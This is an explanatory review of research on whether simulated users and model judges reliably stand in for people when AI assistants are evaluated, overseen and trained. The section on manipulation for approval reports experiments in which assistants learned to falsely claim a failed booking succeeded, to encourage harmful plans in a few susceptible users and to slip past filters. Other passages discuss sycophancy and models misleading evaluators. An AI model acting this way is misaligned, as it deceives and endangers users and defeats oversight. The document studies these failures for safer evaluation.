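In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) asked 39 students to call a bus information service from a quiet laboratory about three set journeys, and compared their calls with 200 from the public. The service completed 80.7% of the students' calls and 67% of the public's. Real callers interrupted more, asked for help more often and had shorter conversations, perhaps because they were standing in a noisy street and worried about missing a bus. Most of them began by naming a bus route, while the students often began with the place they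 were leaving from. Regular passengers know their bus by its number, a habit the students could not get from their instructions.

Three years later, several research teams built competing versions of the service. Black, Burger and colleagues report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* how the versions performed, first with speech researchers who called with set tasks and then with the people of Pittsburgh. A fourth version did not reach the public test.

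| | Success with researchers | Success with real callers |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

System 3 clearly outperformed System 4 in the controlled test but fell behind it with the public. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, since the gap between the two was about two and a half times its standard error in both tests. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, while System 3 gave callers less guidance. Both systems misrecognized about 28% of the researchers' words in the controlled test. With real callers, the figure rose to 42.5% for System 3 but only to 35.7% for System 4. Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers spoke in much the same way however a system prompted them, so System 4's guidance gave it little advantage in the controlled test.

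Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, so these percentages can't be used to estimate the size of the gap today. The reason for the reversal could still apply. An assistant that waits for users to explain themselves may do better than a more directive one with patient participants who have read a clear description of the task, but worse with people who have not worked out what they need. Black and colleagues also show that a ranking can change from one group of real people to another, and a paired study of simulated users and participants would not detect this.

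Familiarity may also have affected the ranking. One of the three versions was the service that people in Pittsburgh had been calling since 2005, though Black and colleagues do not say which. If it was System 4, some callers already knew how to talk to it, and part of its success came from their experience. No callers had such experience with the other two versions.

Comparable evidence on language models is scarce. Jain and colleagues found that stored memories made several models more sycophantic, but their study covered only two weeks of use and measured the change in the assistant. Long use also changes the user. After a year of daily use, someone may have learned to describe problems in a way the assistant handles well, which would raise its success rate. They may also have stopped checking its answers, and so could miss a mistake that a newcomer would catch. An evaluation that starts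 every conversation afresh misses these changes, whether a model or a person plays the user.

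## Simulated judges in place of human evaluators and overseers

An evaluator may use a simulated judge to find out which of two answers people would prefer or which one is correct. Which of two condolence letters reads better is a matter of taste, so if most readers prefer the plainer letter, a model that predicts they will prefer the ornate one is wrong. But whether a contract lets a tenant leave early has a correct answer. A person overseeing an AI system's legal advice can misread the contract, and a model standing in for that person may read it correctly.

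A simulated judge of taste is good to the extent that it agrees with people, but whether a simulated overseer should match people or be as accurate as possible depends on its use. A company that wants to catch an assistant's errors needs the most accurate overseer available, while testing whether people could supervise the assistant requires an overseer that makes the mistakes people make. If people catch 60% of the assistant's false statements, a simulated overseer that catches 80% makes human supervision look safer than it is, and one that catches 40% could lead a developer to drop a method that works.

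### Predicting preferences in PRISM-X

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared four versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, in an experiment with 530 people, which GPT-4o repeated in the role of each participant. The first version was the ordinary model. The researchers trained the second on the pooled preferences of everyone in their earlier study, and the third to adapt to each participant's own past ratings as well. The fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions. The human participants talked to all four side by side in four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. They rated each version from 0 to 100 after every round. On average, they rated the individually trained version 5.8 points higher than the ordinary model, the pooled version 4.3 points higher and the prompted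 version 3.6 points lower.

GPT-4o had a profile of each participant's background, values and wishes for how AI should behave. In one condition, it read transcripts of the participant's four conversations and ranked the conversations. In the other, it received only the instruction about the topic, held four new conversations and ranked those. Reading transcripts is easier because the real person has already decided what to talk about and how.

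Kirk and colleagues compared each simulated ranking with the participant's by Kendall's τ, which for four models is

τ = (C − D) / 6

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0. People are not perfectly consistent either, so the researchers also compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by that participant's own ratings.

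| | τ with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | Ranked the first-listed model best | Ranked the last-listed model best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants themselves | 0.57 | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading transcripts | 0.22 | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, new conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.57 means that two rankings agree on about 79% of pairs, and a τ of 0.11 means that they agree on about 56%. The human baseline is demanding because participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, and they might have agreed with themselves less a week later. It is also too strict for the new conversations, since a participant who held four new conversations might rank the models differently too. But that objection does not apply to the transcripts, where GPT-4o judged exactly what the participant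 had judged and still fell far short of the baseline.

The simulated judges did much better on the overall order. With new conversations they reproduced it completely, and with transcripts they swapped only the top two models, which people did not reliably separate when choosing a favourite. Even a judge that orders only 56% of pairs correctly will usually get the overall order right after 1,855 rounds, provided its mistakes don't favour a particular model.

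However, a judge that always chose the longest reply would also have reproduced the human ranking, except that the two trained versions would have tied for first. Their opening replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 262 for the prompted version. People and GPT-4o both favoured longer conversations, to a similar degree. GPT-4o's agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that it could rank models whose answers were equally long.

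Presentation order affected GPT-4o far more than it affected people. In the new conversations, GPT-4o was over six times as likely to rank the first-listed model best as the last-listed one. Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models each time, this bias made individual verdicts worse but did not favour any model overall. A developer who always listed their own model first would give it a large advantage unrelated to its quality.

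The simulated participants also chose different topics from real people, often familiar policy debates such as remote work or a universal basic income. Only real people raised some of the more sensitive subjects, including abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and immigration to Britain, and events too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. Real conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, but simulated conversations on that subject were still very alike. An evaluation that relied on the simulated conversations would have covered little of what people wanted help with.

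These differences changed how the assistants behaved. Another language model rated their replies as more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated when GPT-4o played the user. In human conversations, sycophancy from one side tended to precede more of it from the other, but in simulated ones the assistants became less sycophantic after flattering messages from the user. A simulated judge that also writes the user's messages can therefore misjudge an assistant and change the behaviour it is judging. GPT-4o was already old when *PRISM-X* appeared, and Kirk and colleagues gave it only a written profile, so their results do not show the limit of what simulated judges can do.

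A simulated judge that matched human preferences perfectly would still reward flattery. Participants were more likely to rank a model best when it was more sycophantic, and GPT-4o shared this preference, so a developer who relied on either would tend to choose a more sycophantic model. Participants' preferences also depended on how the researchers measured them. The model that people addressed first or wrote to most was their stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

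### Human and model judges of debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having two copies of a model debate and a judge decide which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

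*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with both human and model judges on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. Model judges also improved, so in this study, testing with them alone would have correctly indicated that debate helps people. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

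Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) then ran a much wider range of tests using weak language models as the only judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate was little better than asking the judge directly when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, and it could make much weaker judges less accurate. The experiments had no human judges, so a developer could not use them to confirm whether the same would be true of human overseers.

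Later studies tested people and models on the same debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, and the judges could question them. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

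GPT-4o, acting as a judge without a persona, was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost exactly as often as people. Yet it gave the same verdict as the human judge only 67.9% of the time. If a person is right with probability h and a model with probability m, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a true-or-false question with probability

hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

which is about 58% here. The model was therefore more like the people than chance would make it, but it still reached the opposite verdict on about a third of the claims. Equal accuracy can hide very different mistakes.

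Giving GPT-4o personas with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs raised its accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters also had this information, but its agreement with people, at 66.1%, did not improve. The personas helped GPT-4o judge the claims without making it a better simulation of the people. An evaluator who used it to predict people's accuracy after a debate would have overestimated that accuracy by about eight points.

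The differences were larger in Carro's experiments with 507 people, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates on little-known scientific and technical topics. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, so accuracy before the debate was close to chance. The researchers tested model judges without belief instructions and with instructions to hold a true or a false belief.

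| Judge | Ordinary judge, before → after debate | Told what to believe, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Without assigned beliefs, every model in the table finished more accurate than people but gained much less from the debate. The models probably knew many of the answers from training and had little room to improve. The effect of debate also varied by model, with GPT-5.2 improving significantly and Claude Sonnet 4 probably getting worse. An evaluator could therefore have concluded that debate helps or harms human oversight, depending on which model they used as the simulated judge.

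Telling the models what to believe brought their final accuracy close to people's, but the debate still helped them less. Its effect on their accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 9.9, compared with a gain of 16.3 for people. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. The instructions asked the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to abandon it for strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may therefore have been following instructions, whereas a person who changes their mind doesn't have to choose between conflicting instructions.

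Debate's record may be mixed partly because debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found a benefit only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge. This would explain why people gained the most, since they knew the least. It also means that an evaluator who upgrades a simulated judge may make debate look less useful without learning anything about people.

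Good average results do not guarantee that people can resist a dishonest debater. In Carro's experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which tested debates designed to exploit human biases, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

### People who question the model themselves

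Human overseers can also question an AI system directly, but they have sometimes done worse this way than they would have by trusting it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could consult an old version of GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

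People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model. If they had always accepted its answers, they would have been right 75% of the time. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers relied on it less and did better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

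A simulated overseer that evaluated every argument carefully would not reproduce this tendency to defer. These experiments used old models and non-experts, so the exact percentages have little bearing on expert oversight today. But they show that an evaluator should compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the model alone.

### When judge and assistant make the same mistakes

A model judge can be accurate in general and still miss a particular assistant's mistakes. If both learned from similar text, they may share misconceptions, and the judge will then approve wrong answers based on them. A human overseer also has misconceptions, but they may be different.

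Suppose the judge answers each question itself and marks the assistant right whenever their answers match. The error in its estimate of the assistant's accuracy is

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(only the assistant is right)

Suppose an assistant is right on 60% of questions with four options, and a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own is right on 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same wrong answer to about 2.7% of questions, and only the assistant is right on 12%. The judge therefore estimates the assistant's accuracy at about 51%. If they are instead both wrong on 15% of questions, with the same wrong answer on 9%, only the assistant is right on 5%. The estimate then rises to 64%, which is higher than the assistant's true accuracy, even though the judge is still right on 80% of questions.

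*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models chose the same wrong answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. That baseline is low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When models were used as judges, each overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

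In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that shared mistakes bias a judge's marks, although neither study had people judge the same answers for comparison.

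A judge from another company may still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

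Shared errors also make panels of judges less useful than they look. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For Hossain's three judges, this is only 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

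Kohli estimated that samples of ten human judgements were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people share errors too, but less often. This comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Carro's results are consistent with this on questions with independently established answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%, while no way of combining votes from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced a significant gain from the debate.

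### When a model is the better overseer

The strongest argument for model judges is that they are often more accurate than the people who could replace them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI system, both with web search, to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

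People still did better where the AI system was unsure. It checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of runs that gave the same verdict as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

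to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI system had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the verdict made them rely on it too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so a company would have to keep checking whether the help still worked.

This method fails when the AI system is confidently wrong, because no person sees the sentence. Shared mistakes are likely to be of this kind. An evaluator choosing an overseer needs to know how many of the assistant's errors each candidate would miss, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A model judge with 92% accuracy makes 80 mistakes. If 40 of these are approvals of wrong answers and 40 are rejections of correct ones, it catches only 10 of the 50 errors. A person with 80% accuracy whose mistakes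 are spread evenly catches 40 errors but also rejects 190 correct answers. The person is the safer overseer if a missed error could injure someone, and the model may be the better choice if every rejected answer is costly to recheck.

If a company will use a model as the overseer after release, testing with that model evaluates the actual overseer, not a simulated person. The evaluator does not need human participants to show that the judge resembles people, but does need questions whose correct answers are reliably known, including some that the assistant gets wrong.

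## What happens when an assistant is trained against simulated people

Developers use simulated people to train assistants as well as to evaluate finished ones. The training rewards whatever behaviour gets the best results with the simulated people. A simulator that accurately predicted existing assistants' results with real people may no longer do so for an assistant trained this way, because training can produce behaviour that works only on the simulator.

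Suppose a simulated user approves of any reply that ends by asking whether the answer was helpful. Existing assistants seldom do this, so a paired study finds a small simulation gap. An assistant trained against this simulated user will eventually ask the question, receive a high score, and start asking it after every reply, which real people find tiresome. The simulation gap then grows, even though the simulator hasn't changed, because every reply now includes the one thing the simulator gets wrong.

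An assistant's simulated result is its result with participants plus an error, s = p + e. Training raises s, and a larger e does this as well as a larger p. If p and e vary independently across the candidate assistants, each with a normal distribution, the share of a lead in s that is real is on average

σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_e²)

where σ_p and σ_e are the standard deviations of p and e. With 6 points for the real results and 2 for the errors, 90% of a lead is real. Training tries stranger behaviour than any existing assistant shows. If the errors there have a standard deviation of 12 points, only 20% of a lead is real.

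### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described a related problem in economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that a model can forecast the economy well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy. Levitt and List note that their own argument resembles the Lucas critique, because they too expect behaviour to change when important parts of a situation change.

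The models he criticised had the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed x and kept F and θ as they were. But F and θ summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect to happen. A new policy can change those expectations, and θ with them.

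One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend a fraction k of the income they expect to last and ignore temporary ups and downs. If V_L is the variance of lasting income and V_T that of temporary income, past data will show people spending

k × V_L / (V_L + V_T)

of each extra dollar. With k = 0.9 and half the variation temporary, this is 45 cents. A government that relies on this figure when it announces a permanent tax cut will be badly wrong, because people will spend 90 cents of each dollar. The estimate was correct for the period it came from, so a better fit to past data would not have helped.

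A new assistant can change its users' behaviour in the same way. People who learn that an assistant never asks questions may start to put more into their first message, while a simulator fitted to older conversations does not change. The error with the assistant that keeps asking whether it has helped has a different cause, because the simulator was always wrong about how people respond to that question. Showing participants many unusual replies before training might have exposed that error, but it could not have shown how people would behave after months with an assistant that did not yet exist.

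### Simple human models and a cooking game

Researchers studied this problem with simple human models before they had language models to play users. The Boltzmann-rational person described earlier chose between two outputs. In a game with many possible actions, the same noisily rational person takes action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β again stands for reliability. If three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0 and β is 1, the person takes them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. Such a person's mistakes are random, and the costly ones are rare. Real people also have habits, such as always walking clockwise around a kitchen, and an assistant trained with a noisily rational partner gets no practice with those.

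Other training methods use no human model and pair an agent with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent, but in cooperative games a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed this difference in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for serving soup.

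Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together, but their scores fell sharply when they were paired with a model that imitated recorded human play. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while their partner filled the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues also trained agents with a human model. For each kitchen, they split about 16 recorded human-human games in half and built an imitation model from each half. An agent trained with the first model and tested with the second clearly beat the self-trained agents. It still scored lower than an agent trained with the second model, even though both models were built by the same method from the games of similar players. A planning program that relied on the first model got stuck in loops when it was paired with the second.

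The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three of the five kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two, but its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-trained agents, for example by stepping aside when an agent kept to one route. The imitation model could not learn, so the simulation exaggerated how much an inflexible partner would lower the score. People's adaptation here is close to the change in behaviour that concerned Lucas.

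Three later *Overcooked* studies trained agents with more varied partners, then tested the agents with people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tested its agents with an imitation model first and then with real players. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 participants, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73.

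The Minecraft assistant described earlier is a more encouraging case. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players before choosing one to train the assistant with. Three of them show the range:

| Player | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Imitation of recorded play | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
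| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 80% |

The prediction error is higher when a model gives a low probability to the actions people took. The noisily rational player predicted people poorly and built far too fast. Pure imitation predicted single actions best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. The combined player came close on both prediction and building speed, although the imitation data came from only 18 sessions with five people.

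In simulation, the assistant trained with the combined player reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players also needed fewer actions with it. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. The reward may have contributed to this success. The assistant earned points for correctly placed blocks, which a program can count, so it could not gain by getting a simulated player to approve a badly built house.

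### Four simulators, one assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of one small language model and changed only the user simulator. The simulated user sent up to five messages in each conversation. A conversation has no simple outcome to count, so two other language models scored each one as a whole. Training raised the assistant's average score.

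All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first role-played a user from written instructions and a goal. The second did the same but began with a real user's opening message. The third also received a persona, such as an impatient person. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, and it also began with real opening messages.

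The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play vs starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with tuned simulator vs starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
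| Trained with tuned simulator vs trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with plain role-play raised the assistant's score with its own simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but human participants showed no detectable preference for the resulting assistant.

The human study included only the simplest of the role-playing simulators, which also lacked real opening messages, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the tuned simulator's advantage. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with a different group of language models as judges. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 55.4% of comparisons against the starting assistant. Adding real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the tuned simulator won 68.4%, so the added realism closed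 less than half of the gap between plain role-play and the tuned simulator.

A larger model made a better training partner only when it had learned from real users:

| Simulator | Model size (parameters) | Win rate over starting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with personas | 14 billion | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personas, newer model | 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personas, newer model | 32 billion | 63.3% |
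| Tuned on real users | 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Tuned on real users | 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Tuned on real users | 32 billion | 75.0% |

The differences among the three role-playing simulators are not significant. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a person. Larger tuned simulators, by contrast, were better at predicting what real users wrote next. The tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing and was not significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

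*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that assistants trained with a learned simulator met more checklist items than those trained with a prompted one.

### Testing with a different simulator

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not met in training. One of these was a second tuned simulator, built from separate conversations that mostly involved newer assistants. The scores are out of 100:

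| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants score within about a point of one another when tested with plain role-play, but differ by up to ten points when tested with the second tuned simulator. A developer who tested only with plain role-play would therefore conclude that the choice of training simulator hardly matters. In conversations with the first tuned simulator, the lead of the assistant trained with it grew as the conversation went on, so a test of one or two turns would have missed part of the difference.

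Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a cheap substitute for a human study. In their data, the tests rank the assistants correctly but overstate the value of the weakest training. With either tuned simulator playing the user, the assistant trained with plain role-play led the starting assistant by about 12 points, but people saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the same two models scored the assistants in both training and these tests, so any habit that scored well in training would score well again, whoever played the user. A more independent test would also use different models as judges.

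The tuned simulator used in training had learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a new assistant may lead conversations in directions those people never took. Suh and colleagues warn that the assistant could then exploit the simulator's errors. They suggest starting from real, unfinished conversations and simulating only the next few turns. This gives errors less chance to build up, but an assistant trained this way may never learn that a clarifying question can help several messages later. Developers could also collect new conversations with the changed assistant and retrain the simulator on them, much as Carroll and colleagues proposed for *Overcooked*.

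In another experiment, making simulated users less informative did not by itself improve the assistant. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, hid random sentences of a simulated customer's replies from the assistant. On shopping tasks, an assistant trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time with complete replies and 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being hidden. An assistant trained with sentences hidden at that rate succeeded 47.1% and 39.2% of the time, so it did worse with complete replies and no better with incomplete ones. Telling an assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask for information five times as often but barely changed its success rate. Training that gave credit for individual turns as well as for the whole conversation did improve results on booking tasks. The experiment hid sentences at random, whereas real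 customers are more likely to leave out details they don't know are important.

Bao and colleagues also found that three training runs with identical settings could differ by 6.1 points on the booking tasks. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so their intervals account for variation in who took part but not for variation between training runs. But all three sizes of tuned simulator beat every role-playing simulator on WildBench, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result.

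### Learning to manipulate for approval

The danger is greater when the reward is the simulated person's own approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before this training, the model behaved acceptably in almost all of the situations they set up. In one situation, the booking system failed when the assistant tried to book a ticket. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

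In therapy-like conversations, the researchers made only some simulated users susceptible, meaning those users would reward the assistant for encouraging something harmful. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores on these tests without removing much of the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies in the booking task, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

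Williams and colleagues did not test the trained models on real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They argue that the result matters even if their simulated users resemble only a small minority of real people. That argument is reasonable as a warning that such training can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often real users would reward manipulation or how many would act on it.

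Later evidence from people supports parts of the argument. Participants in PRISM-X tended to prefer more sycophantic models, and Google DeepMind's experiments showed that a model instructed to manipulate can change what people believe and do. The study with the most similar training, by Wen and colleagues (2024) and cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead the people who evaluate its answers to factual and coding questions. None of these studies tested whether an assistant trained on simulated approval goes on to manipulate real people.

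### What a validation covers after training

A paired study measures a simulator's accuracy only for the assistants in the study. If a developer then trains a new assistant against that simulator, the developer has to test again with human participants, preferably more than once if training continues.

Outside evaluators face the same problem when they do not know how an assistant was trained. Bao and colleagues point out that developers train and test tool-using assistants almost exclusively with simulated customers who cooperate and give complete information. A high score on a customer-service benchmark may therefore partly reflect practice with that kind of customer. Comparisons between two assistants are most likely to mislead when only one has had this practice, because the simulation error then probably differs between them. Evaluators could ask developers which simulators and judges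 they used in training, and test with different ones.

Even a new human study can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 participants would include two of them on average, too few to change an average rating much, and has about a 13% chance of including none. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies from the training conversations, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, but usually only the developer has those conversations.

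## Study designs that test whether simulated results hold for people

When a simulated test and a test with real people disagree, the developer needs to know why. The simulator may misrepresent people, the tasks may mean little to participants, or participants may behave differently because researchers are watching. Economists separate these causes by running a series of experiments that change one factor at a time.

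### From the laboratory to the field

Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, warned that laboratory control may be an illusion if the task is artificial to the people doing it. They classified experiments into four types. A *laboratory experiment* puts a convenient group, usually students, in a situation that the researcher has built. An *artefactual field experiment* keeps that situation but recruits people from the market under study, such as farmers or professional bidders. A *framed field experiment* gives these people a real task with real goods or wages, but they know they are being studied. In a *natural field experiment*, people do what they normally do, unaware that a researcher has varied something.

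List divides the gap between laboratory and market into four parts. These steps first remove the difference in population, then the difference in environment, and finally both people's awareness of being studied and their decision to take part, because the researcher asks nobody to join.

List illustrates the value of changing the participants and the setting in separate steps with research on the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction and overpays. Students and professional bidders both overpaid in an unfamiliar laboratory auction, but the professionals avoided the mistake when the auction resembled the ones they knew from work. A researcher who compared only students in a laboratory with professionals at work might have blamed the students' inexperience and missed the effect of the auction format.

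Economists begin with people, so the corresponding sequence for AI needs an extra design at the start:

| Design | What changes from the previous design | What a failure to reproduce the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with assigned tasks | – | – |
| Participants with assigned tasks | A person replaces the simulator | The simulator misrepresents how people do the task |
| Participants with their own tasks | People bring their own goals, knowledge and stakes | The result depended on the assigned tasks |
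| Randomised versions among ordinary users | People neither know about the study nor choose to join it | Scrutiny or selection affected the participants' results |

A study that assigns tasks to participants corresponds to a laboratory experiment if they are general recruits, and to an artefactual field experiment if they are the assistant's intended users. Running both would isolate the effect of the population. A study in which participants bring their own tasks corresponds to a framed field experiment. Companies such as Amazon and Uber run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of customers. List counts these tests as natural field experiments.

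Some steps still change several factors at once. Harrison and List name six that make an experiment more or less like the field: the people, the information they bring, the goods, the rules, the stakes and the surroundings. Someone asking about their own tax bill differs from a participant given an invented one in at least information and stakes. If a result disappears at this step, the evaluator can return to assigned tasks and change only one factor, for example by paying participants for a correct answer.

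A field trial also gives up some control. Researchers can still assign versions at random, but List points out that they have to rely on the market for three other conditions: one person's version doesn't affect another person, people use their assigned version, and researchers observe everyone's outcome. Users of an assistant can break all three by sharing its answers, switching to a competitor or leaving.

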